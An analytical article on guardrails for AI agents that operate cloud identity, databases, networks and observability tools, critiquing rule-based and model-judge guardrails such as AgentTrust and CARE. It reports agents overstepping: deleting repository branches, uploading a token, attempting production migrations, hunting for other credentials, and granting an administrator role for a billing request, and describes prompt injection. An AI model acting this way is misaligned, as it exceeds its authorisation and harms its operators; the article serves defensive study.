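# Guardrails for AI agents that operate cloud identity, databases, networks and observability tools: which threats a rule can catch and which need judgement

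## What an infrastructure agent does and what a guardrail can see

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to read files, run commands or send requests to other software. An infrastructure agent has tools that reach the systems a company's software runs on. It can restart a server, change who may log in, query a database or silence an alarm. Administrators and on-call engineers used to do this work by hand. Cloud providers sell such agents. Microsoft offers the Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services up), and Amazon Web Services has released its DevOps Agent for general use, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026).

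A wrong action on these systems can destroy or expose data, so operators can put a guardrail between the agent and its tools. The guardrail checks each action (one tool call with its parameters) before it runs. Some guardrails are short lists of forbidden commands, and others are language models that review what another model is about to do. Both kinds are limited by the information they have when they check an action, because some dangerous actions look exactly like harmless ones.

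### The agent loop and the four kinds of system

An agent receives a goal from a person or an alert, then works in a loop. The model picks an action, a tool runs it, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents each action as a random draw from the model, given the user's prompt, the record of all earlier actions and results, and any memory the agent keeps between tasks. The same request can therefore produce different commands on different days. Because earlier results are part of the input, a line in a log file or on a web page can influence what the agent does next.

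Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a documentation page for the Azure SRE Agent, gives an example of the loop. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a production service. The agent queries the monitoring data and finds that memory use has been climbing for two hours and is now at 94%. It checks for recent deployments, finds none, and retrieves a note that a restart fixed the same symptom before. It proposes a restart, an engineer clicks "Approve", and the agent restarts the service and checks that memory use has fallen, to 42%. Most of these steps only read data, and only the restart changes the state of a live system.

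Four kinds of system come up again and again in this work:

- **Cloud identity** systems hold the rules on which person or program may do what in a cloud account. An ordinary action there gives a new colleague read access to a storage account.
- On a **database**, the agent might fetch a hundred rows to answer a customer's question.
- On a **network**, it might open one port in a firewall so that two services can exchange data.
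- **Observability** tools collect the logs, measurements and alerts from which engineers learn what their systems are doing. The agent reads them constantly and sometimes edits them, for instance to raise the threshold of an alert that fires too often.

A small change can make any of these actions harmful. The agent might grant a broader role, run a query that copies the whole customer table somewhere else, open a port to the entire internet, or silence an alert just before it would have revealed a fault.

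### Valid credentials do not settle whether an action is wanted

Conventional access control checks whether an account has permission to take an action, and an infrastructure agent usually does. The Azure agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool except a few that the product forbids outright, and according to Microsoft, an agent with the "Contributor" role on a group of resources can manage everything in the group. AWS likewise uses identity roles and connections to other tools to determine what its agent can reach. Microsoft's *Run modes* distinguishes permission from approval. Permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, run modes determine whether it should ask first, and the agent acts only if both allow it.

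*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two invented but plausible cases in which permission checks alone would not stop a harmful action. In the first, an agent has to fix a database connection that keeps timing out. It guesses that a firewall rule is blocking the connection and adds a rule that opens the database to every address on the internet. Its deployment role allows this. In the second, an agent has to keep disk use below 80% and finds a backup volume at 95%. It assumes that a directory named "active" holds backups still being compiled and deletes the contents, but the directory holds the restore points for the production database. The command has correct syntax and sufficient permissions, and it destroys the only usable backups.

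Real incidents follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the guardrail in the company's coding agent, lists several from an internal log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal compute cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to a model taking initiative the user had not intended.

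Restricting an agent's permissions helps, since an agent that cannot delete backups will not delete them. Microsoft recommends starting with access to a single resource. But it is hard to decide in advance which permissions an agent needs, because people deploy agents partly for tasks that nobody has listed. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish "least privilege" (only the permissions the work requires) for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. These are questions for public comment, and the project's NIST web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), still gives its status as soliciting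 comments.

*AIRGuard* (2026) proposes determining the least privilege an agent needs for each action. It reports that stricter checks reduce unauthorised side effects, but that coarse policies also block legitimate work. Even a perfect set of permissions would reduce misuse but not eliminate it. For example, an agent that debugs failed logins may need to read stored passwords, and the same permission would let it read them for any other purpose.

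### Four verdicts and four causes

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guardrail with four verdicts, in rising order of severity. "Allow" runs the action unchanged. "Warn" also runs it, but alerts the operator or logs a note. "Review" pauses the action until a human or a stronger automated check has looked at it. "Block" refuses it.

The practical divide is between "warn" and "review", because a warning lets the action go ahead. Yang calls a warning a reversible signal, but the action it accompanies may be irreversible. A warning about deleted backups tells the operator about the loss sooner but doesn't restore them. Review is only as good as the reviewer. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* has a three-way version (allow, ask, deny), and when the Azure agent runs in autonomous mode, "ask" becomes automatic approval. After a block, the agent usually keeps working, and *Influence Is Not Authority*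 (2026) notes that it may or may not still reach the outcome the user authorised.

What makes an agent attempt something dangerous in the first place? Anthropic lists four causes:

- **Overeagerness.** The agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. It hits a login error, say, and starts searching configuration files for other credentials.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges the blast radius, meaning how much damage the action can do. It takes a shared resource for a test resource, or somebody else's branch for its own. The deleted restore points in He and Yu's scenario belong here.
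- **Prompt injection.** Somebody has planted instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and these redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests each released model for it.

A guardrail does not need to identify which of the four causes is present, since the remedy is always to stop the action. But the causes leave different evidence. An attacker has a reason to make a harmful action look routine, and Yang's threat model assumes such an adversary. An overeager agent does not disguise its action, which is sensible problem-solving that goes beyond what the user agreed to, so a guardrail that looks for signs of hostility will find none.

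### Lexical and semantic threats

The surface of an action is the command, query or request and its parameters, which can be read without looking anything up. Yang sorts dangerous actions by whether the danger is visible on the surface.

A lexical threat is a dangerous action whose text contains a fixed pattern that harmless actions almost never contain. Yang's examples include a command to delete a machine's whole file system, a setting that makes a storage bucket publicly readable, and a command that grants full administrative rights over a cluster of servers. A surface rule, which is a deterministic test on the text, handles these well. Such a rule can be short. A sample script in Microsoft's documentation returns "block" if a command matches any of three patterns: forced recursive deletion (`rm -rf`), running a command as administrator (`sudo`), or making a file writable by everyone (`chmod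 777`).

Which text "harmless actions almost never contain" depends on the traffic. An alarm on `sudo` works well on a machine where agents never need administrator rights, but it fires all the time on one where they install software every day. Microsoft's first pattern would catch the deletion in He and Yu's backup scenario, because the agent uses `rm -rf`, but it would also catch every routine clearance of old backups done with the same command. So whether a threat is lexical depends on the actions a company's agents normally take, and a pattern that reliably identifies a threat at one company can be useless at another.

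A semantic threat is a dangerous action that has the same or nearly the same surface as a harmless one, so judging it depends on its destination, scope, content or purpose. The two actions form a twin pair. Yang's purest example comes from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets, which the command `kubectl get secret` reads. An engineer or agent might run it to find out why a program cannot log in to its database, while a thief might run it to collect credentials for breaking into other systems. The two commands can be identical, and Yang concludes that "no function of that string can separate them."

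Siu and colleagues take the same view more generally. In their example, an instruction to delete a file by its number is legitimate cleanup in one setting and data destruction in another. They argue that an action is safe or unsafe only in relation to its context.

When a harmful command and a legitimate one have the same text, a guardrail that checks only the text must allow both or block both. Either choice can be reasonable, and Microsoft's documentation has an example of each. The sample policy on its tool access page allows every command that begins with `kubectl get`, which as written includes reading secrets. For Key Vault, Azure's own password store, Microsoft blocks all of the agent's commands to prevent exposure of credentials, so an engineer with a legitimate reason has to find another way to run them.

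### The limit on a guardrail that sees only the surface

Suppose a guardrail reads only certain features of an action, *x*, which may be the entire command. Among all actions with the same *x*, a share *p* is dangerous and the rest are harmless. If the guardrail allows them all, it errs on the dangerous share, *p*, and if it blocks them all, it errs on the harmless share, 1 − *p*. Even the better of these two policies errs on min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the smaller of the two shares.

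Stopping a random fraction *q* of the group does not help. The average error rate is then *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, a weighted average of the two error rates above, so it cannot fall below the smaller one. Over all traffic, the lowest possible error rate is the average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*) across every value of *x*, known as the Bayes error.

This derivation does not depend on how the guardrail turns *x* into a verdict, so it applies equally to a regular expression and to a language model that sees only *x*. A model may estimate *p* better than the person who wrote the rule, and so pick the better policy more often, but it cannot improve on that policy. Yang uses the identical-string argument against rules and recommends a judge for semantic threats. A judge is a language model that reads an action with some context and returns a verdict, and it can exceed the limit only by using that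 context. Where Yang's judges outperform rules in tests, the test cases must have given them information that the rules did not use.

An example with invented numbers shows how one extra fact can make a guardrail more accurate. Suppose 100 reads of a secret look identical to the guardrail, and 5 of them are thefts. Allowing them all makes 5 errors, and blocking them all makes 95. Now suppose the guardrail can also check whether the agent's task named the secret, which is true of 94 of the 95 harmless reads and 1 of the 5 thefts. Allowing only the reads where the task named the secret makes 2 errors, because it blocks one harmless read and allows one theft.

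| | Harmless reads | Thefts | Better verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task named the secret | 94 | 1 | allow | 1 |
| Task did not name it | 1 | 4 | stop | 1 |

The errors fall from 5 to 2. The command has not changed and the guardrail has not become any cleverer.

An extra fact reduces errors only if it changes the best verdict for at least some of the actions. If the task had named the secret in 60 of the 95 harmless reads and 3 of the 5 thefts, most reads would still be harmless whether or not the task named the secret. "Allow" would remain the better verdict in both groups, so the guardrail would make the same 5 errors as before.

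Counting errors also gives a missed theft the same weight as a needless stop, which few companies would accept. If a theft is twenty times as bad as a needless stop, allowing all 100 reads gives a weighted total of 100 and stopping them all gives 95, so the best fixed answer changes from "allow" to "stop". With the extra fact, the total drops to 21, from one missed theft (20) and one needless stop (1), so the fact is more valuable under this weighting than when all errors count equally.

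Thefts are presumably much rarer than 1 in 20, which makes the guardrail's job harder. If there were 5 thefts among 10,000 reads and the other proportions stayed the same, the task would fail to name the secret in about 105 harmless reads and 4 thefts. Blocking all of these would stop about 105 legitimate reads to catch 4 thefts, so letting everything through would cause fewer errors. The "review" verdict makes sense here because a person who checks these reads, and can find out more about each, has a chance of catching 4 of the 5 thefts. But the person has to pay attention, and He and Yu warn that operators who see dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly.

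Experiments show the same overlap. *Influence Is Not Authority* examines guardrails that measure how strongly outside content drives an agent's action, on the assumption that strong influence suggests an injection. But a user can ask for a transfer to Alice and leave the agent to look up her account number, and the agent cannot make the transfer unless that number influences it. In the study's 24 matched cases, the user's authorisation, the required value, the exact action and its intended effect all stay fixed, so a guardrail that reacts to where the value came from is reacting to something harmless. In the tests, a single threshold on the influence score could avoid every false alarm only by missing most of the matched unauthorised actions. The score does measure influence, but authorised and unauthorised actions can have similar scores, so moving the threshold to reduce false alarms means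 missing more unauthorised actions, and vice versa.

Siu and colleagues state the limit more starkly. In their framework, a defence that does not check every security-relevant part of the context is structurally unable to tell their legitimate and malicious cases apart. That is correct for cases that differ only in the unchecked part, but the arithmetic above shows that in mixed traffic, checking one well-chosen fact can remove most of the errors without checking the whole context.

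### Where the deciding fact lies

A guardrail could get the extra fact it needs from three places, which require quite different mechanisms.

**Sometimes the evidence of harm is in the text but can take many forms.** One of Yang's twin pairs consists of a database query that fetches a hundred rows and one that copies the whole table of users to an outside destination. Yang classes their surfaces as identical, which is too strong, since a database engineer would notice the difference at once. But bulk copying can be written in many ways, and a rule that bans one keyword covers only one of them. In the derivation, *p* may be close to 0 or 1 for the full text of each query, which makes the theoretical limit very low; the rule fails because it uses only a small part of that text. A language model that reads the whole query can do better without looking anything up.

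**Sometimes the missing information is in a record that the guardrail can look up.** A command that uploads code to a repository may be routine or a leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public. The command's text may not show which it is, but the hosting service has a record. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's guardrail now checks that record before the upload runs, and checks a repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work. The Azure agent similarly checks for a management lock, which administrators put on resources that nobody should modify.

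A contextual rule may be enough for facts of this kind. Such a rule is a deterministic test that also uses information from elsewhere, such as who owns a storage bucket or whether a database is in production. It requires no judgement about intent, but somebody has to build the lookup and keep the record accurate. If a database that customers depend on is still labelled "test", the guardrail will repeat the agent's honest mistake.

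Whether an action is acceptable can depend on **what a person authorised**. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of two payments made with the same tool for the same amount, which differ only in the authority behind the recipient. That authority often rests on something a person said, and people are often imprecise. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A record could show who owned that job, but not whether it was the one the user meant. Anthropic therefore instructs its guardrail to check whether the user authorised the action, not merely whether the action relates to the user's goal, which is a much easier test to pass.

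*AIRGuard*'s rule is that "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." To apply it, a guardrail has to identify which text in the agent's context led to the action and determine whether that text came from someone entitled to give orders. Siu and colleagues define idealised functions that would do both, but acknowledge that in practice the answers have to be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

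An organisation can move part of this third category into the second by writing down beforehand what it trusts and what an agent may access. Claude Code lets users list the web domains, storage buckets and repositories they trust, and a company could require a ticket that names each secret an agent may read. A person or a language model has to interpret the rest.

Judging a single action can require information from more than one of these places. A guardrail can't tell from the command alone whether the secret read is legitimate. It also needs the cluster's configuration, to check whether the failing program uses that secret, and the request, to check whether anybody asked for that program to be debugged. With the configuration but not the request, it would still approve the theft of any secret that a failing program used.

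## An experiment in writing more rules: AgentTrust

A guardrail that reads only the text of a command cannot tell a dangerous command from a harmless one with the same text, however many rules it has. How much this matters depends on how often dangerous actions look like harmless ones. Yang, an independent researcher, tried to find out with the AgentTrust guardrail, described in two 2026 papers. Version 1 consists mainly of 170 rules, with an optional judge. For version 2, Yang wrote more rules and compared the old rules, the enlarged set and several judges on 189 unfamiliar actions.

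The old rules gave the right verdict on 48.1% of these actions and the enlarged set on 56.1%. Three strong judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. The extra rules made no difference on actions involving databases, software packages and observability, which Yang takes as proof that rules cannot catch semantic threats.

The evidence is weaker than that. The extra rules covered cloud accounts, Kubernetes and software builds, so they unsurprisingly missed dangerous database queries. The judges did better than the rules, at least on databases, but part of their lead may come from information the rules never used.

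### Version 1

AgentTrust receives each action as a record of its type, the tool, a plain-language description, the parameters and the payload (the exact text that will run). A normaliser first rewrites disguised shell commands in plain form, for instance by expanding variables, without running anything. The rules then check for dangerous patterns involving identity settings in the three largest clouds, containers, Kubernetes, credential files, log deletion, and database commands that grant privileges or alter users. If several rules match, AgentTrust applies the most severe verdict, so a new rule can make a verdict stricter but never more lenient.

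Yang built two test sets for version 1. The first has 300 actions and guided the development of the rules. Its labels follow a written rubric covering whether the effect can be undone, how far it reaches and whether it touches credentials. By design, any two actions with the same type and payload get the same label, so the set cannot contain the purest kind of semantic threat, in which identical commands need opposite labels.

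The second set has 630 actions, which Yang wrote after freezing the rules. But when one of these actions exposed a gap, Yang added a rule for it and kept the action in the test. The rules' 95.4% accuracy on this set therefore includes actions they had been adjusted to handle, as Yang acknowledges. Without the normaliser, the rules miss 54 of the 344 dangerous actions (15.7%) instead of 22 (6.4%).

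Version 1's judge lowered overall accuracy. The judge, an open-weight language model called DeepSeek-V3, also classified every action that the rules had not blocked, and AgentTrust applied the stricter of the rules' verdict and the judge's. On the 300 actions, misses fell from 7 to 1, but false alarms rose from 3 to 12 and accuracy dropped from 95.0% to 88.0%. On the 630 actions, accuracy dropped from 95.4% to 90.5%.

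Yang's explanation for the drop, that harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones, cannot be right for the 630, which contain 344 dangerous actions and 188 harmless ones. The correct verdict for the other 98 is "warn". With the judge, there were 5 more false alarms and 21 fewer misses, but 31 fewer correct verdicts. So at least 26 of the losses must come from the "warn" group, where the judge was stricter than the label. Accuracy here means an exact match among four possible verdicts, and much of it reflects agreement on how serious each risk is.

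DeepSeek-V3 raised false alarms about routine work, such as copying files to a staging server or applying a configuration to a part of Kubernetes that no customer uses. It was cautious because it lacked the information that would have settled these cases. Yang points out that it had no access to project policy or to labels that distinguish test systems from production.

### The 189 new actions

For version 2, Yang assembled 189 actions in eight categories, each of which mixes harmless actions with dangerous ones that resemble them. A second annotator, who is not an author, relabelled the whole set without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With this mix of labels, that means the two people gave the same verdict on about 88% of actions and disagreed on roughly 20. The most accurate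 judge departed from the official labels on 28, so some of a judge's "errors" may be differences of opinion.

Version 2 uses two error rates besides accuracy. The false-positive rate is the share of actions labelled "allow" that receive any other verdict, even a warning. The false-negative rate is the share of actions labelled "block" that receive "allow" or "warn", so sending a dangerous action to review counts as catching it. The published rates imply that the set has 58 harmless actions, 87 dangerous ones and 44 in between.

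The added pack covers cloud services, Kubernetes and CI (continuous integration, the automated systems that build, test and release software). Yang wrote it after studying development examples from the same families of threat, then tested it on the 189. Yang calls it a "steelman", the strongest version of the opposing argument that rules fail only because nobody has written enough of them.

The counts below are reconstructed from the percentages the paper reports for each category. They add up to 189 and reproduce all three overall scores exactly.

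| Category | Label in version 2 | Actions | Old rules correct | With added pack | Opus 4.8 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell persistence | lexical | 22 | 16 (73%) | 17 (77%) | 18 (82%) |
| Files and configuration | mixed | 24 | 12 (50%) | 14 (58%) | 19 (79%) |
| Cloud identity and secrets | mixed | 20 | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) | 20 (100%) |
| Outgoing network traffic | semantic | 23 | 12 (52%) | 15 (65%) | 19 (83%) |
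| CI and infrastructure code | semantic | 25 | 9 (36%) | 12 (48%) | 24 (96%) |
| Software packages | semantic | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| Observability | semantic | 27 | 16 (59%) | 16 (59%) | 21 (78%) |
| Databases | semantic | 28 | 8 (29%) | 8 (29%) | 24 (86%) |
| **All** | | **189** | **91 (48.1%)** | **106 (56.1%)** | **161 (85.2%)** |

### Why the three unchanged scores show little

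The rule pack caught 17 more dangerous actions, which cut the false-negative rate from 52.9% to 33.3%. It caused no new false alarms, so the false-positive rate stayed at 22.4%, or 13 of the 58 harmless actions. Yang explains the unchanged scores with the twin-pair argument that a new rule merely exchanges a miss for a false alarm. The results contradict this, because such exchanges would have raised the false-positive rate.

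An added rule can only make verdicts stricter, so an unchanged total means that the pack flagged no harmless action that the old rules had allowed. The pack therefore avoided the problem that is supposed to make rules useless here, where a rule that catches an attack also flags its harmless twin. The simplest explanation for the unchanged database score is that the pack had no rules that applied to the database actions, which would fit its description as a cloud, Kubernetes and CI pack. The same goes for packages and observability.

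A fairer test would have included rules for databases. Yang's example of a query that copies the whole users table contains a phrase that ordinary queries rarely use. A rule for that phrase would catch only some forms of bulk copying, but it would still raise the 29% score if the test contained any of them. Yang had development examples to work from and may have judged from experience that no useful database rule existed, but the experiment did not test that judgement.

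The dataset calls the observability category "observability_benign_hard", which suggests that many of its actions are harmless but look alarming. The old rules got 11 of the 27 wrong. If most of those errors were false alarms, the new pack could not have corrected them, because it only added rules, and an added rule cannot relax a verdict. Correcting them would have required narrowing or deleting old rules.

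Adding rules improved two of the five categories that Yang's table marks as semantic: network traffic went from 52% to 65%, and CI from 36% to 48%. Yet the text lists both among the categories "with stable signatures". The claim that rules never help with semantic categories can't be proved wrong if a category is reclassified as lexical whenever it improves. To avoid this, an experimenter would have to sort the actions before running any rules, and sort them individually rather than by category, since a dangerous database action might be an obvious deletion or a query that looks routine.

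As further evidence, Yang reports that a "cheat" set of rules tuned to the benchmarks scored only 47.6% on the 189 actions. This set adds just four rules, which match invented domain names such as evil.com from the earlier tests. The result shows only that memorising names does not help with new material, which hardly anyone would dispute.

AgentTrust's earlier releases suggest that a low starting score can reflect poor coverage rather than a limit on what rules can do. An early release with 22 rules scored 44.3% on the 300 actions, about as badly as the 170 rules did on the 189. The next release, with 68 rules and broader patterns, scored 94.0%. Yang developed the rules against those same 300 actions, so this result overstates the improvement.

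None of this affects the logical argument about commands with identical text. But the experiment doesn't achieve its purpose, which was to show how much of the problem consists of such cases.

### Better rules on shell commands

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also shows that deterministic checks can improve a good deal without a judge, at least for shell commands. Its guardrail first rewrites each command in a standard form and parses it into its grammatical parts. It then scores the command's structure, the kind of program it runs, the files it touches and any known dangerous patterns, and adds these scores using fixed weights. Commands with low totals pass, those with high totals fail, and only those in the middle go to a judge.

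This allows distinctions that a list of forbidden words would miss. CARE scores reading a system file differently from writing to it, even when the path is the same, because reading is usually part of ordinary diagnosis, while writing may change how the machine starts up. It can also follow a link to find which file a command will really touch, a small lookup beyond the command's text.

Liu and colleagues scored the guardrails by F1, which combines the share of stopped commands that were dangerous with the share of dangerous commands that were stopped. The best of the simpler rule systems scored 72.62%. CARE scored 84.99% with its deterministic checks alone and 85.64% with the judge. Better analysis of the command raised the score by about 12 points, and the judge added less than one.

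These results don't carry over to Yang's semantic categories. The text of a shell command often shows that it is dangerous, and the guardrail in this study receives neither the user's request nor the conversation, so its judge had little extra information. CARE also treats any access to a file of secrets as risky, whatever the reason, so it does not distinguish a debugging read from a theft. With the judge, the guardrail wrongly flagged only 0.91% of harmless commands, but on a balanced test set that figure and the F1 score imply that it missed about a quarter of dangerous commands.

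The AgentTrust results come from preprints by a single author, who also wrote the rules and built the tests. The study does not replicate AgentTrust, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

### How good the judges were

Yang tested five judges with the same prompt: three models from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8), GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and a DeepSeek model as a deliberately weak baseline.

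| | Accuracy, 630 familiar actions | Accuracy, 189 new actions | False positives, new actions | False negatives, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 95.4% | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Rules with added pack | – | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | 87.1% | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
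| Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The rules did better than every judge on familiar actions but worse than every judge on new ones. On the new actions, only three correct verdicts separated the first of the three strongest judges from the third, so their order means little.

The overall lead is far too large to be luck, but each category contains few actions. On databases, Opus 4.8 got 24 of 28 right and the old rules got 8. Even if all four of the judge's errors were on actions that the rules got right, two equally good methods would produce a gap this wide only about once in 600 tests. On observability, the judge got 21 of 27 right and the rules got 16. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 59% to 89% for the judge and from 41% to 75% for the rules. Even if the judge was right wherever the rules were, which is the assumption most favourable to it, chance alone would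 produce such a gap about 6% of the time. The data therefore do not firmly establish that the judge is better on observability, one of the three categories at the centre of Yang's argument.

On the new actions in the table, Haiku missed 10 of the 87 dangerous ones, while Anthropic's stronger model, Sonnet, missed 2. Neither raised a false alarm, so Sonnet could improve on Haiku only by missing fewer. These results go against Yang's conclusion that stronger models bring fewer false alarms rather than fewer misses. Yang reasons that even Haiku catches the semantic attacks that rules miss. Only DeepSeek, with 18 false alarms and 5 misses, fits Yang's description.

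The judges may have done better than the rules partly because they had more information. Version 1's prompt gives the judge the description of the action as well as its payload, with room for further context, whereas the rules search the payload for patterns. If a test action's description mentions that an agent is reading a secret to debug a failing program, that purpose is available to the judge but not to the rules. A fair comparison would give both the same fields, or report how the judges perform without the description.

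A judge can also use knowledge from its training. In version 1, three of the nine wrong verdicts on the 300 actions involved packages whose names imitate the names of popular packages. Yang notes that the rules cannot recognise such a name without a database of genuine packages. A large language model has probably seen the genuine names many times, which would help it in the package category. A lookup in an up-to-date list might work just as well, but Yang did not include one in the comparison.

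Neither version tests whether knowing an agent's earlier actions helps. AgentTrust can recognise seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. When Yang switched this part off, the scores on the 300 and 630 actions did not change, because the tests present every action on its own. In real use, earlier steps might reveal a command's purpose when its text does not.

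### Rules and a judge together

Combining the rules with the judge gave the best results on familiar actions. The judge returns a verdict and a confidence score. It can only make the rules' verdict stricter, and only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, accuracy on the 630 actions rose from 95.4% to 98.3%. Misses fell from 21 to 3, while false alarms stayed at 4. Version 1's judge had also reduced misses, but it acted on every suspicion, including the weak ones that the threshold now mostly removes.

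Yang reports the best setting for each dataset, so 98.3% is probably a little optimistic. The choice of judge hardly matters, since the other three judges in this test (DeepSeek was not among them) reached between 97.5% and 98.1%. The threshold does matter and has to suit the model. GPT-5.5 on its own flagged 19.7% of the harmless actions in this set and needed a stricter threshold than Anthropic's models. Yang set the thresholds by hand and says that a company using another model would have to tune them again.

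On the 189 new actions, the same combination scored about 78%, worse than the judge alone. The old rules raise false alarms on 13 of the 58 harmless actions in this set, and the judge cannot withdraw them because the combination only lets it make verdicts stricter. Yang therefore lets the judge decide on unfamiliar actions and treats the rules as advice.

That solution requires the guardrail to detect which actions are unfamiliar. In the experiment, Yang knew which test set each action came from. A company's agents mix familiar and unfamiliar actions. They may run a command that the rules cover well, then one for a service the company adopted last week. The 98.3% and the 85.2% come from two different configurations, and no test shows how well a single system would choose between them.

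### Learning from earlier verdicts

Calling a language model to judge every doubtful action takes time and money, so Yang looked for ways to reuse its verdicts. When a verdict rests on a fixed pattern, AgentTrust can turn the pattern into a new rule. For semantic threats, the obvious equivalent is to store each verdict and apply it to similar actions.

This failed when Yang tested it on 98 of the 189 actions. It gave the right verdict in about 58% of cases, roughly what one would get by always giving the most common answer. The method looks for the stored action with the most similar text. For a dangerous action with a harmless twin, that is likely to be the twin, which has the opposite verdict. Using a neural network to compare the actions by meaning did not help. Neither did using only the closest matches, since no cut-off produced verdicts that were right 95% of the time. Looking up verdicts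 by an action's text has the same limitation as a rule that checks only the text.

Showing the stored cases to a judge worked better. The judge reads several similar past actions with their verdicts, then decides the new case for itself. Without precedents, it got 70% of the 98 actions right. With precedents based on its own earlier verdicts, it got only 72%, because about 30% of those verdicts were wrong. Yang then stored a precedent only if two judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, had agreed on it. This discarded 38% of the candidates, but 97% of the rest were correct, and accuracy rose to 84%.

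These scores correspond to 69, 71 and 82 correct verdicts out of 98. The improvement from 69 to 82 is substantial for a test of this size. The drop from 81% to 78% in the observability category is a single action, which is too small to support Yang's claim that unchecked precedents "poison" that category. There were also no dangerous leaks without the two-judge check, although Yang credits the check with "zero dangerous leaks".

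The gain is hard to interpret because precedents with the correct human labels produced 79%, which Yang calls the ceiling, yet the judge did better with precedents that were 97% correct. The five extra correct verdicts might be chance, or the choice of cases in the memory might matter more than whether every label is right.

The category sizes Yang reports for this test show that the 98 actions were those on identity, networks, observability and databases. Opus 4.8 got 84 of these right in the earlier test with no memory, while the judge with the checked memory got 82. Since Opus helped to choose the precedents, the memory may largely have passed on Opus's verdicts to a judge that began well below it. This could still save money if that judge is cheaper to run, but it isn't evidence that a guardrail can teach itself to be better than the best judge it already has.

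### Zero hard blocks

In Yang's three test sets, none of the judges blocked a harmless action. Yang also claims that AgentTrust never will, and that at worst it will warn about a harmless action or send it to review. The paper presents this partly as a guarantee built into the design, but a guardrail can't guarantee it, because even if it blocks only the actions it classifies as harmful with high confidence, some of those classifications can be wrong.

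Only 58 of those harmless actions belong to the new set. If the true rate of wrongful blocks were 5%, a test with 58 harmless actions would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would be wrongly blocked about 50 times a day. Pooling all 379 harmless actions from the three sets lowers the upper limit on the rate from 5% to about 0.8%, but 321 of them come from the two older sets.

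The larger number in the paper, zero wrongful blocks in 45,000 actions, adds almost no evidence because it comes from a simulation that reuses verdicts Yang had already measured. If none of those verdicts is a wrongful block, the simulation cannot produce one, however long it runs. The simulation, which has 30 streams of 1,500 actions each, does show how learning might affect the results over time. The share of actions that need a judge falls from 50% to 44%, and accuracy on the semantic cases rises from 71% to 80%, while overall accuracy rises only from 84% to 85%.

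Yang acknowledges much of this, describing the simulation as a replay and warning against reading much into differences of a few points within a category. The paper also notes that real traffic would contain a different mix of actions and attackers who adapt to the guardrail. Yang expects only the ranking, not the percentages, to carry over to real use, with judges ahead of rules on semantic threats.

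A guardrail that never hard-blocks a harmless action can still delay users' work. When GPT-5.5 judged the 630 actions on its own, it flagged 37 of the 188 harmless ones. None of these flags counts as a hard block, but each one sent to review would have stopped the agent until somebody looked at it.

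## Cloud identity: a request for billing access answered with an administrator role

Someone at Anthropic asked Claude, the company's language model, to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude picked a role that gives full administrative control of the cloud account. According to Anthropic, which published the case in August 2026, Claude Code's guardrail caught the mismatch before the grant went through.

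Anthropic doesn't name the cloud or the role, or say who was to receive the access. The recipient could have read the bills, but also deleted servers, copied databases and appointed more administrators.

The guardrail that caught this is a language model, but a much simpler check might have caught it too. Agents at most companies rarely have a reason to grant full control of an account, so a surface rule could send every such grant to a human without looking at the request. Anthropic's documentation on permission modes lists granting cloud permissions among the actions Claude Code's guardrail blocks by default.

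If Claude had picked a role that can read the bills and also change the payment details, the mistake would have been smaller but harder to catch with a rule. Many people in a finance department need that role, so it would be excessive only because the user asked for less, and nothing in the text of the grant would show that.

### Principals, policies and roles

Cloud providers call this part of their systems identity and access management, or IAM. Each request to the cloud has a principal (the person or program making it), an action and a resource, such as a file or a database. A policy is a list of statements that allow or deny such requests. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) explains that AWS grants a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. A statement can also have conditions, such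 as requiring the request to come from a particular network.

A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a while. When they do, AWS issues temporary credentials, which expire after a set time (an hour, in AWS's own sample code for agents). The program that takes on the role can attach a session policy, which narrows the permissions for that session only. An agent with a broad role can therefore do one job with credentials that only allow that job.

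An agent can do damage here either by changing what other people and programs can do, as in the billing case, or by using access that nobody meant it to have.

### The fact that decides each threat
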